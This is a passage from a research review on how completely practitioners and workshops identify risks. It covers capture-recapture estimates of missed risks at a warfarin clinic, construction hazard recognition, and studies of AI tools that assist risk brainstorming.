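The farmers' knowledge was most reliable when it concerned sheep, grass and what a farm could cope with. It didn't show how dangerous the lamb was to eat, so officials assessed that with monitoring surveys from 2010 and 2011. The surveys put the average dose for the people most exposed at less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. By then, scientists had started asking farmers about practical matters before acting. In 1997 they discussed alternatives to the restrictions, such as giving lambs clean feed or dosing sheep with a chemical that reduces caesium uptake. Farmers and other groups rejected many of these because they would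 damage the land, spoil the lamb's natural image or cost too much for what they achieved.

### Focus groups on humanlike AI

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* reports on seven focus groups with 30 technology workers in the United States, one group for each of six job roles and one mixed. Participants voted on statements, including one that humanlike AI brought more or new risks to their work, then discussed their answers. Only four trained AI models, and another five worked for organisations that sold their own generative AI products, so most knew the technology as users or from dealing with other people's use of it. The paper came out in December 2025, but the groups met in October and November 2023, when the tools were much weaker than today's.

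The researchers sorted the concerns into six hazards: extra work, misplaced trust, convincing fakes, worse experiences and less human contact, uneven knowledge of AI, and the replacement of workers. Each hazard includes both things participants had seen and things they feared.

A policy analyst who had worked at a transport startup said that fraudsters there submitted large numbers of realistic forged identity documents. The analyst couldn't keep up without wrongly flagging genuine ones, and eventually left the job. The analyst saw the forgeries directly but probably inferred that AI had produced them, since forgeries aren't labelled as AI-made. An engineer received a Linux command from an AI tool and realised that running it would have been "horribly dangerous to the system". The engineer didn't run it, so there was no incident to record in a database. A content manager was offered an article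 on cleaning a kind of microwave filter that, the manager said, has to be thrown away. A user researcher interviewed someone who wondered whether the researcher was an AI.

Other participants worried that children would trust chatbots too much, that people would stop learning to be creative, and that the next generation would confuse talking to AI with talking to people. These may be reasonable predictions, but the participants could not have seen most of them happen by late 2023.

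Of the 35 quotations about fraud and abuse, 27 came from policy workers. This fits the idea that people notice the risks their jobs have trained them to look for. An organisation that asked only its engineers might hear little about forged documents. However, the study had just three policy analysts, and one of them had left a job over the problem. How much they talked about fraud doesn't tell us how common it was.

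### A workshop with 39 workers from 26 countries

Zhang and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Workers' Perspectives on AI Training for Responsible AI Use*, combined a workshop with later interviews, which makes it easier to separate imagined risks from experienced ones. The hour-long online workshop, held in July 2024, had 39 participants who worked in human resources, labour law, standards and staff training. In three groups, they discussed scenarios about a tracking and scheduling tool, warehouse scanners and an AI assistant for performance reviews. Zhang had matched each scenario to a threat to workers' rights, such as discrimination.

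Participants asked whether a manager could still overrule the performance tool, whether a productivity tool would penalise people for taking necessary breaks, and whether AI would recognise the speech of someone who is hard of hearing. These are good questions to ask a vendor, but they don't show that any participant had experienced these problems. Zhang and Lee also acknowledge that the scenarios and prompts could have influenced the answers.

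In the following weeks, 17 of the participants gave interviews about their own experience, and several described specific events:

- One had nearly lost a job because a manager misread the output of an automated performance review.
- A standards specialist's organisation received a request from a field office for a list of its publications. ChatGPT had invented the titles.
- A government labour lawyer asked an AI tool for ideas for training labour officers. The answer relied on data that the lawyer knew the country had not published online, and addressed a problem the country didn't have.

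Each of these people was well placed to notice an error. The field office had a plausible list of publications, and the mistake came to light because the request reached the organisation that had supposedly published them. The labour lawyer could spot the third error only by knowing what the government had and had not released. A researcher testing the same tool from abroad might have marked the answer as correct.

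The topics also changed between the workshop and the interviews. Several interviewees doubted that their colleagues knew what AI was, a concern that had not come up in the workshop, where every scenario began with an AI tool. Workshop participants had raised AI's effects on physical health, but only one interviewee did. The interviewees disapproved of AI surveillance at work, but 15 of the 17 weren't sure whether their own employers used monitoring technology, so their objections may be justified but are not reports of surveillance.

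Wilton Park's *Risks when humanitarians use AI* (2024) summarises a meeting at which small groups examined case studies and listed risks such as overreliance on AI tools and the loss of local detail. It recommends including frontline workers' experience in decisions but, like the Ministry of Defence's log sheet for SWIFT, doesn't mark which risks came from experience.

### Remembered warnings and forgotten ones

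Deane and the Cumbrian farmers are famous because they turned out to be right. An inspector who warned about a harmless dust in 1898 would not have a chapter in a book about early warnings. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that conflicts in which local knowledge proved more sensitive to local conditions had become "favored sites" for research. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book that took Wynne's study as a model, points out that the book's researchers interviewed local people after an environmental problem had arisen. The sample would not have included people whose concerns came to nothing.

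The objection is correct. These cases show that practitioners sometimes know something important that experts have missed, but not whether this happens with one warning in two or one in two hundred. More success stories wouldn't help, because people would have chosen them in the same way.

A fair count has to start with the warnings and check whether later evidence supports them, as a study of medicines did. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* searched the medical literature for later research on 56 suspected side effects, which researchers had published after analysing databases of voluntary reports. It found no research that confirmed a suspicion, and one study that contradicted the suspicion that antiviral drugs caused miscarriages. Nobody had published an adequate test of the other 55, so we can't tell how many of them were real. Most warnings about AI at work have probably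 gone unchecked too.

The benefits office could do better on a small scale. It would need to write down every warning when someone makes it, including the ones that sound silly, and specify what would count as the warning coming true and by when. Someone who doesn't know who gave the warning should then judge the result. The office would also have to search independently for faults that nobody had mentioned, because otherwise it could never discover what its caseworkers had missed. It could then calculate two figures:

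share of warnings that were right = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

share of faults that someone warned about = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Judging caseworkers' warnings requires both the share that were right and the share of faults they caught, since a caseworker who warned about everything would miss nothing but be wrong most of the time. Suppose the office records 30 warnings in a year. Tests confirm six, rule out 14 and leave ten unresolved. Between 20% and 53% of the warnings were right, depending on how the unresolved ones turn out. A manager who remembered only the six confirmed warnings would think the caseworkers were never wrong. If an audit of the drafts then finds three more faults that nobody had warned about, the caseworkers caught six of the nine confirmed faults, or 67%.

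The time limit depends on the harm. A year is long enough to find out whether the assistant skips pages, but mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. Anyone who closed the count in 1908 might have recorded Deane's warning as a false alarm.

A warning that prevents harm can also remove the evidence that it was right. If the engineer changes the shared folder after hearing that the assistant might mix up two claimants, and no mix-up happens, the warning looks unnecessary. The office can avoid misjudging the warning by running the same-surname test before the engineer changes the folder.

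## How many of the risks does a workshop find?

The benefits office can easily look for risks that its caseworkers missed by repeating the exercise with different staff and comparing the two lists. If the lists barely overlap, each group must have missed many risks, and there are probably others that neither found.

### Two workshops at one clinic

Potts and colleagues made this comparison at the London warfarin service. They recruited two groups of five with no members in common, each with three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. None of the participants had used such methods before. The same facilitators ran a SWIFT session with one group and an HFMEA session with the other later that day. Both groups worked from the same diagram.

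The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the HFMEA group listed 72. Two researchers then looked for each risk on the other group's list.

| | SWIFT list | HFMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 61 | 72 |

The numbers of full matches differ slightly because one broad entry could match two narrower ones. More than half of the entries on each list had no counterpart on the other.

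The overlap varied a lot from step to step. For measuring how quickly a patient's blood clots, each group listed five risks, and four of the five matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed five risks and the HFMEA group listed 13, but none fully matched. A blood test may have fewer ways to go wrong than scheduling an appointment does.

Both groups also largely missed problems the service already knew about. Besides the poor communication with family doctors, these included which clotting meter to use and how to check its accuracy, which the service's governance board had discussed at length. Nobody in either group mentioned hygiene, needle injuries, or that a patient's paper and electronic records might differ.

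The diagram explains part of this, because it covered only the work the service controlled and left out the meter and the clinic rooms. But it did include the blood test, so it doesn't explain why ten people didn't mention needles. Perhaps needles were so familiar that nobody thought them worth listing as a risk.

Each method had only one group, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. The HFMEA group also had much more time. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two groups applied ordinary FMEA to the same process. The groups mapped the process similarly, but few risks appeared on both lists, so different people can produce very different lists with the same method. A long list can also miss obvious risks. One hospital's FMEA missed the most commonly reported failure.

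### Estimating what neither group found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area when they can't count them all. Suppose they catch 50 animals, mark them and let them go. Later they catch 40, and 10 of these have marks. Marked animals make up a quarter of the second catch, so the original 50 are probably about a quarter of the population, or about 200 animals in total. Software engineers use the method too, treating each person who checks a document for errors as a separate catch.

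Potts and colleagues treated the two workshops as two catches. They used a version of the calculation by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of risks on both. Adding 1 in each place makes the estimate more accurate for small numbers and lets the formula work even if the lists share no risks.

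The researchers counted each partial match as half a match. Counting from the HFMEA list, the overlap is 16 plus half of 14, or 23:

62 × 73 ÷ 24 − 1 ≈ 188

Counting from the SWIFT list gives an overlap of 22.5 and an estimated total of about 192 risks. The researchers report 190. Together, the workshops found about 110 different risks (61 + 72 − 23), or 58% of the reported total, so both groups missed about 80. The SWIFT group found about a third of the 190 and the HFMEA group a little under 40%.

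The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. It would fall to between 145 and 155 if every partial match counted as a full one, and rise to between 250 and 265 if none counted. The two researchers agreed only moderately when they first matched the lists independently, so the matching is a real source of uncertainty.

When wildlife researchers identify animals from genetic samples, errors in reading the samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper that applies capture-recapture to citations in mathematics. The ghosts make the population look larger than it is. A workshop produces a similar ghost when two groups describe the same risk so differently that nobody recognises the match, or when someone lists a risk that couldn't happen.

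### Why the true total is probably higher

Ghosts would make 190 too high. There are stronger reasons to think it is too low, and they come from the method's other assumptions. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, lists four:

- The researchers match the cases on different lists correctly.
- No cases enter or leave the population during the study.
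- The lists are independent, so appearing on one doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on another.
- Every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

The second assumption is reasonable because the clinic was unlikely to change much in one day, but the third is not. The groups never spoke to each other about the workshops, but they had the same diagram, facilitators and mix of professions, and their members came from the same institutions. Anything that made a risk easy for one group to see would tend to make it easy for the other. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty with cancer registries that combine death certificates and hospital records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, so their overlap can make the registry look more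 complete than it is.

For two lists, Sun and colleagues' equations give the number of unseen cases as:

unseen = odds ratio × (only on list A × only on list B) ÷ on both lists

The odds ratio measures how strongly the lists depend on each other, and it equals 1 if they are independent. In the clinic study, about 38 risks were only on the SWIFT list, 49 were only on the HFMEA list and 23 were on both. With an odds ratio of 1, both groups missed about 81 risks, which agrees with the researchers' estimate. If the HFMEA group's odds of finding a risk were twice as high when the SWIFT group had found it as when it hadn't, the odds ratio would be 2. Both groups would then have missed about 162 risks, and the total would be about 270. If the groups had somehow divided the work between them, the odds ratio might be 0.5 and the total only about 150.

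The two lists fit all these possibilities equally well. A review, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three sources because two can't show how much they depend on each other. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) goes further, arguing that every such estimate rests on an assumption the data can't test, and that nobody should publish a total unless that assumption is appropriate. By that standard, Potts and colleagues should perhaps have left out their estimate of 190, although they say it holds only "under certain assumptions". The low overlap is still good evidence that each group missed a lot.

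A blind spot that both groups share is worse than ordinary dependence. If neither group could have thought of a risk with that diagram in front of them, it affects neither the lists nor the overlap, so the formula would give the same answer whether there were ten such risks or 500. Some of these risks were important, such as poor communication with family doctors. So 190 is best understood as a rough estimate of how many risks similar staff might list if they kept repeating such exercises, and the full number is probably larger.

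### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows how many risks the clinic had, but researchers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had each searched written requirements for errors. The documents included requirements for a cash machine and for satellite ground software, and each contained between 15 and 29 errors that the experimenters had put back in. Briand and colleagues formed imaginary teams from the people who had checked each document, applied several formulas to their results and compared the estimates with the true numbers.

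The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four people, no formula met the researchers' standard for accuracy, which required a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme results. With three people, the formula they thought performed best was typically 27% too low. This is partly because some errors are easier to spot than others. Everyone finds the easy ones, so the lists overlap and the formula gives a low estimate of how many errors remain. Briand and colleagues also note that an underestimate may do more harm than an overestimate, because it leads people to stop looking too early.

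A workshop of five people differs from one person reading alone, so these error rates don't apply directly to the clinic. But the clinic study had only two lists, and its risks surely differed in how easy they were to notice.

El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) give the method some support in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*. They simulated teams of two and found that a formula that allows for differences in the inspectors' ability works well when its assumptions hold. Using it to decide whether to check a document again also led to better decisions than never checking again. Improving on that policy is easy, but managers often have to decide whether to check again. If two groups at the benefits office produced lists with little in common, the manager would have a good reason to hold another session, whatever the exact estimate. A large overlap would be much weaker evidence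 for stopping.

### Hazards on building sites

Construction studies offer another check, because safety specialists can list hazards and count how many of them other people identify. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, examined method statements from three British projects. Planners write these documents to explain how to do a job safely. The study compared the hazards in the documents with those the planners should have identified, given current knowledge. The highest identification rate was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction. At most 6.7% of the documents included every hazard.

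These figures measure what planners wrote, which may differ from what workers notice. A planner might leave out a hazard that seems too obvious, or copy one from an old document without having seen it on site. Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this difference. One paper on construction workers cites a British study, apparently Carter and Smith's, as evidence that "individuals" may fail to recognise up to 33% of hazards.

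*Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020) tested workers directly. The researchers used 16 photographs of American building sites, in which 17 safety professionals with more than 300 years of combined experience had identified 120 hazards. They dropped five hazards that belonged to categories with only one or two examples. They recruited 287 workers, with an average of 13 years in the industry, from 57 workplaces and asked each to list the hazards in two photographs chosen at random.

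| Kind of hazard | Example | Number in the photographs | Average share of workers who recognised each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Unprotected edge | 46 | 60% |
| Electrical | Overhead power line | 9 | 44% |
| Temperature | Hot surface | 10 | 43% |
| Motion | Moving heavy equipment | 27 | 43% |
| Pressure | Compressed gas cylinder | 5 | 15% |
| Chemical | Fumes or asbestos | 13 | 9% |
| Radiation | Ultraviolet light from welding | 5 | 5% |

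The average recognition rate across all 115 hazards is about 43%. The paper's summary reports that workers recognised "less than 10%" of pressure, chemical and radiation hazards, but this is an average for the three categories. The rate for pressure hazards was 15%, which is very uncertain because it is based on only five examples.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the workers. The professionals had examined the photographs together, guided by a list of ten energy sources, such as gravity and electricity, while each worker's answers were counted separately. Photographs also lack smell and sound, so a worker might miss fumes that would be obvious on site. On the other hand, a real site has more distractions, and nobody there asks workers to stop and look for hazards. The study therefore gives better evidence about which kinds of hazard workers overlook than about the share they would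 miss at work.

### Why people miss the same things

*Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (Albert, Jeelani and Han, 2020) reviews several reasons why people overlook hazards. People often stop looking after finding a few familiar hazards, such as things to trip over. They concentrate on the main task and ignore the area around it, and they tend to miss harms that take time to appear, such as illness caused by fumes. In one example, someone didn't report the fumes from a welding job, although an eye-tracking device showed that they had looked directly at it. Telling that person to look more carefully might not have helped, because the problem was deciding what counted as a hazard.

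Training may give a whole workforce the same blind spots. American construction courses emphasise four common causes of fatal accidents: falls, electrocution, being struck by something, and being caught in or between objects. *Focus on the Fatal-Four* (2020) tested more than 280 workers from 57 workplaces and found that they recognised about 57% of the hazards in these categories and 18% of the others. Training may not explain the difference, since an unprotected edge is also easier to see in a photograph than a toxic vapour. But if training did contribute, adding more people who had taken the same course wouldn't remove the blind spots.

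Adding people can raise the chance that someone recognises a hazard. If 60% of workers recognise a hazard and five look for it independently, the chance that at least one will recognise it is 99%. For a hazard that 9% recognise, the chance is only about 38%. Five workers with the same training are probably not fully independent, so the real chances could be lower.

The construction results also show how capture-recapture can underestimate the total when some hazards are easier to notice than others. If two workers examined all 16 photographs and noticed each hazard with the probability that Uddin and colleagues' results imply, each would list about 50 hazards on average, and about 33 would be on both lists. Together they would have found 66 different hazards. Chapman's formula would estimate a total of about 73, which would leave only seven to find. In fact 49 would remain, many of them chemical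 or radiation hazards. The estimate would be too low even if the workers never influenced each other, because the hazards that are easy for one to notice are also easy for the other.

### The number of risks and their importance

The share of risks that a list contains doesn't show whether it includes the most serious ones. The clinic study gives some evidence that a list can miss many of these. The HFMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose.

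The SWIFT group chose the three risks they considered most important. The HFMEA group had found two of these but hadn't rated them as high risks. The third, a failure or delay in referring a patient to the service, overlapped with several HFMEA entries but was too broad to match any of them well. So the groups disagreed about priorities as well as about what could go wrong. The ratings were the participants' own judgements, and nobody compared them with how often patients came to harm.

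The participants were more confident than the comparison justifies. All five people in the SWIFT group and four of the five in the HFMEA group said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patients' care. Nine of the ten also said that their workshop needed more time. The paper is inconsistent about whether the SWIFT group learned of any new hazards. According to its text, only HFMEA participants did, but in its table of answers, all five SWIFT participants said yes. The researchers used the version in the text to support their conclusion that SWIFT was less effective, so that part of their argument is weak.

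People can sometimes judge well what share of the problems they have found. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which software inspectors estimated what share of the errors they had found, and the median error of their estimates was zero. Some estimates could still have been far too high or far too low. The inspectors were also checking a finite document, whereas a workshop on a clinic has no fixed set of material to check.

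Four safety experts rated the risk of the hazards in the 16 photographs, and construction workers were more likely to recognise the riskier ones. Workers may therefore miss less of the total danger than a count of missed hazards suggests. But they recognised few of the hazards in the chemical category, which includes asbestos and silica dust, substances that can kill people decades later.

### What this means for AI

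*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes SWIFT among the techniques for identifying sources of risk in the most advanced AI systems, and cites Potts and colleagues when describing it. AI companies may often use less structured methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. The clinic's workshops missed well-known problems even though they had a method, a map and experienced facilitators. A company that relies on less structured discussion would need some other reason to think its list of risks was complete.

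Some of the clinic's risks closely resemble the risks of using an AI tool at work. Its pharmacists used software to help them decide on doses, and one of the HFMEA group's 12 highest-rated risks was that staff might not understand the limits of the software's algorithm. The SWIFT list had only a partial match for this risk. The benefits office also has documents that go missing, records that disagree and checks that people skip. For risks like these, two groups of caseworkers would probably produce different lists and both miss whatever the map leaves out.

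The percentages don't transfer to AI workshops. An HFMEA group at one clinic found about 38% of a doubtful total, which doesn't show that an AI workshop would find 38% of the risks. The clinic staff were examining an established service, while the benefits office's caseworkers had used their assistant for six weeks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points to a deeper difference, which is that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer who knows exactly how the assistant was built may therefore still be unable to list the ways it could misread a letter. AI systems also differ from one another, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that the same step of an analysis can require different questions for a simple statistical model and for an opaque system that generates text.

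Updates also make capture-recapture harder to use. Suppose one group of caseworkers meets while the office uses version 2.3 of the assistant, and another meets after it changes to version 2.4. If the update fixed the skipped pages, the second group would be right to leave them out, but the formula would count this as a miss and overestimate the total. The office should therefore hold both sessions while it is using the same version.

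*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) makes a related comparison between the risks that AI developers describe in the documents published with their models, a collection of risks from researchers, and the incidents in the AIID. It sorts all three sets into the same categories, mostly with the help of a language model, and compares the share of each set that falls in each category. This can reveal that developers rarely mention a kind of harm that often reaches the news, but not how many individual risks they missed, because a tenth of the entries in two lists could be about privacy without the lists sharing any entries.

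The benefits office could measure completeness more directly. The engineer could add ten known faults to a test copy of the assistant, let caseworkers use it on old files for a month, and then hold a workshop to see how many of the ten they list. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 proposal for testing software by planting errors in it. The main objection, they report, is that planted errors tend to be much easier to find than natural ones. So if the caseworkers listed eight of the ten, they would probably have found less than 80% of the assistant's real faults.

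## Do prompts, incident records and AI tools help practitioners find more?

The caseworkers at the benefits office will miss some risks however well the facilitator runs the session. Before holding another one, the manager could give them something to react to, such as a checklist, reports of failures elsewhere, or a list of risks written by an AI model. People often recognise a problem they wouldn't have thought of on their own, but they may also think mostly of problems similar to those they read about first. Researchers have recently tested several kinds of help, though mostly on people discussing products they didn't work with.

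### AI help for brainstorming teams

Govers and colleagues first held five workshops with 28 people to find out what help teams wanted from AI. An early version of their tool added its own ideas every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The researchers changed the tool so it responded only when a team asked and, in the early stages, offered hints rather than finished ideas. The tool could also group similar notes and look up related cases in the AIID.

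They then ran ten workshops with 54 other people. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion that offers emotional support. Two of these teams used the Futures Wheel, two started with a blank canvas, and two used empathy mapping, in which a team writes down what a particular user would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. One team in each pair had the AI tool. Another four teams used the two structured methods to discuss a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate organs.

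| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The chatbot teams with AI listed 48% more ideas. For the kidney system, the paper's text gives an increase of 22%, but the counts in its table give 41%. Few of the extra ideas for either system were risks. Teams with AI listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system, where most of the extra ideas were remedies. The comparisons were also small, three teams against three and two against two, so ordinary differences between teams could explain the extra risks.

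Five people scored the quality of each idea, drawn from a pool of 90 who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Chatbot risks from the teams with AI scored higher for plausibility (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56) and severity (3.56, compared with 3.30), but about the same for novelty. For the kidney system, the risks were clearly better only in being more specific to that use of AI. The raters didn't need medical experience, so a risk that a transplant surgeon would dismiss could still have scored well.

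Govers and colleagues think the AI helped more with the chatbot because the teams understood the subject well enough to build on the AI's suggestions. Most people can imagine how someone might come to depend on a chatbot. The kidney teams ran out of ideas sooner, and would have found it harder to tell which suggestions fitted the way transplants work. This explanation is reasonable, but the model may also have known less about organ allocation, and with only four kidney teams, the study was less likely to detect an improvement. The tool also ran on GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the models available in late 2026.

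The researchers recruited from universities and companies rather than transplant units, so they didn't test how AI helps people who know a specialised field from their work. If their explanation is right, caseworkers who know the benefit rules should get more out of such a tool than the kidney teams did.

The researchers report that the structured methods had a clear advantage over the blank canvas in the chatbot workshops, so they left the blank canvas out of the kidney workshops. Only two chatbot teams used each method, one of them with AI, so this is modest support for using a structured exercise.

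Teams mostly used the AI when they were stuck or running out of time, and fewer than a quarter of their ideas came directly from it. One participant noticed that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". Facilitators who save the AI for the last ten minutes should leave time afterwards to check its suggestions.

The tool also made participants less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable using it or recommending it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97). They felt this way even though they had just listed more risks and the chatbot hadn't changed, so this kind of reassurance isn't evidence that a system is safe.

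### The same form with and without AI

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test of AI help. They randomly assigned 24 industry practitioners, none of them privacy experts, to one of two versions of a privacy assessment. In both versions, participants described how people might use or misuse a product, worked out what data it needed, and then considered twelve types of privacy risk. One version was a document to fill in, and the other added suggestions from GPT-4.1.

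Thirteen privacy experts rated the resulting reports without knowing which version each person had used. On a six-point scale, the risks from the AI version averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for the document. A 4 means that the expert slightly agreed that the risk was relevant, so people without privacy training did fairly well with a plain form. The study had no group without a form, so it can't show how much the form helped.

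Everyone in the study named exactly three risks, so the results show that AI suggestions improved which risks people chose or how they described them, but not that people found more. The experts also rated the AI-assisted descriptions as clearer, and a clearly written risk may seem more relevant than the same risk in a hurried note. The two products, a meeting summariser and a feature for choosing who sees a social media post, were familiar, like the chatbot companion.

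The practitioners themselves rated the two versions about equally. Usability averaged 76.0 out of 100 with AI and 75.6 without, and usefulness ratings did not differ significantly either. If the benefits office asked caseworkers whether a tool had helped them, it might miss a difference that an expert could see in their work.

### Lists from simulated stakeholders

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested what happens when a team starts from a list that AI has written. Their tool begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other people whom the product affects, such as parents or pharmacists. The tool repeats this step for the new roles and links all the roles in a network. Each simulated stakeholder receives its neighbours' risks, then writes its own. The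 tool can prioritise risks from roles that connect otherwise separate parts of the network, because these may combine different points of view.

The researchers compared the results with 244 risks that 45 people listed in eight of the chatbot workshops run by Govers and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. The paper calls all 45 people AI practitioners, although 43% were researchers and 20% were students.

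For each of the 244 risks, Zhou and colleagues checked the five most similar risks from their tool and from simpler AI methods. They found a match for 108, or 44%. They may have overlooked matches outside those five, but an organisation that replaced its workshop with this kind of tool would probably miss many of the risks that people can identify.

The quality ratings cover only the machine-written risks that a human team had also listed. They leave out the unmatched risks, which could have added something to the workshops' results. On a five-point scale, the best version of the network averaged 3.48 for novelty, compared with 2.98 for a group of simulated stakeholders without a network and 2.32 for a single AI model. One risk with the top novelty score was that people might rely too much on the chatbot, which the researchers acknowledge earlier literature had already described.

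In a second experiment, 40 young people who often used chatbots, most from non-Western backgrounds, formed eleven teams. Each team read a list of 20 risks and then made a Futures Wheel about the chatbot companion. Five teams read risks from the earlier workshops, and six read risks from the simulated stakeholders.

| Average risks per team | Started from the workshops' list | Started from the simulated stakeholders' list |
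|---|---|---|
| First ring (direct consequences) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

A difference of five or six risks per team would be useful if it held up. But the paper reports no significance test, and with so few teams, one or two talkative groups could account for much of the difference. The researchers counted and categorized the risks, but didn't have anyone rate whether the extra ones were plausible or important. They also studied only one use of AI.

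A more serious gap is that every team received a list, so the researchers couldn't tell whether lists help at all. The workshops' list might have made people less inventive, in which case the AI's list could have been no better than having no list.

The two lists also differed in style. The workshops' list included fragments such as "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively". The AI's list used full sentences that often gave a cause and a result, for example that users could misunderstand advice about a medication and take it incorrectly. A team asking "what happens next?" can continue more easily from sentences like these. An editor might have closed part of the gap by rewriting the workshops' fragments as full sentences.

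### Who finds the systemic risks?

Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people thought of were more systemic and long-term than those from AI, which mostly concerned the model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues report that people who started from AI-written risks found more systemic risks than people who started from human-written ones. Both findings could be true, though they seem to conflict, because Govers and colleagues compared people's ideas with AI's, while Zhou and colleagues compared what different people wrote after reading a list of AI-written or human-written risks.

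The lists fit the earlier observation, since only four of the simulated stakeholders' 20 risks appeared under "systemic impact", compared with six of the workshops' 20. The teams may have taken concrete failures from the AI's list and then worked out the wider consequences. If so, the benefits office should ask an AI model for specific faults and ask its caseworkers what those faults would lead to.

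There isn't enough evidence to be confident about this. Govers and colleagues based their observation on reading the ideas, without counting how many were systemic. Zhou and colleagues did count, and found that teams with the AI's list named more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 per team, compared with 2.4). They also treated the outer rings of the Futures Wheel as evidence of systemic thinking, but a distant consequence can still affect only one family. For example, a skipped page could lead to a wrong refusal, then missed rent, then an eviction. The AI tools also differed, since one answered a team's requests during the discussion and the other selected risks beforehand from many simulated points of view.

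### Anchoring

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, could explain some of the differences between the eleven teams. Half of the risks on the AI's list were technical, such as the chatbot becoming overloaded or connecting poorly with other systems. Teams that read this list named an average of 3.5 failures or limitations of AI systems, while the other teams named none. The workshops' list mentioned data breaches and privacy, and the teams that read it named slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5, compared with 1.0).

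Zhou and colleagues conclude that the practitioners' risks anchored people to conventional concerns. By the same reasoning, the AI's list would have anchored the other teams to the risks on it. That list may have been a better starting point, but a team using it could still neglect whatever the AI left out. For instance, neither list could include a problem specific to the benefits office, such as caseworkers approving drafts without reading them because of a backlog.

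One participant in Govers and colleagues' workshops worried that the AI "can influence us" and said the team might otherwise have had different ideas. Another said nobody in the group wanted to use it until they had their own ideas. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on SWIFT likewise recommends that people come up with their own ideas before using a checklist. The benefits office can do this by collecting everyone's individual notes before showing them any list.

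General prompts may anchor people less than finished examples do, because caseworkers still have to think of an event themselves when the facilitator asks about "wrong person" or "wrong time". None of these experiments compared how strongly the two kinds of prompt anchor people, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Giving two groups the same list also ruins an estimate of how many risks they have missed. Suppose two groups of caseworkers each list 40 risks, with 12 in common. Together they have found 68, and Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 128, which leaves 60 to find. Both groups then receive the same 20 AI-written risks, all of them real and new to everyone, and copy them down. Each list now has 60 risks, with 32 in common:

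61 × 61 ÷ 33 − 1 ≈ 112

The groups have now listed 88 different risks, so the formula gives an estimate of only 24 remaining. But if the original estimate of 128 was right, 40 remain. The copied risks increase the overlap but aren't evidence of how thoroughly the groups searched, so for this calculation the office should use only what each group wrote before seeing the list.

### Using past incidents

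An incident record describes something that happened, which an AI-written list may not, but the manager still has to judge whether it could happen at this office. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool to help with that judgement. The tool uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 AI products from a website where companies announce them.

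A language model describes each product and incident under eight headings, including the type of technology, the field where it is used and the intended users. The tool then ranks the incidents by how many headings match the new product and how similar the written descriptions are. It shows the top five, with AI-written scenarios of how something similar might happen and suggestions for preventing it.

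Incidents from a different field can be useful. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The products do different jobs, but both hold sensitive information. But an incident involving a similar product may not be relevant if the new product has a safeguard. One participant in the study said that a privacy problem might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent.

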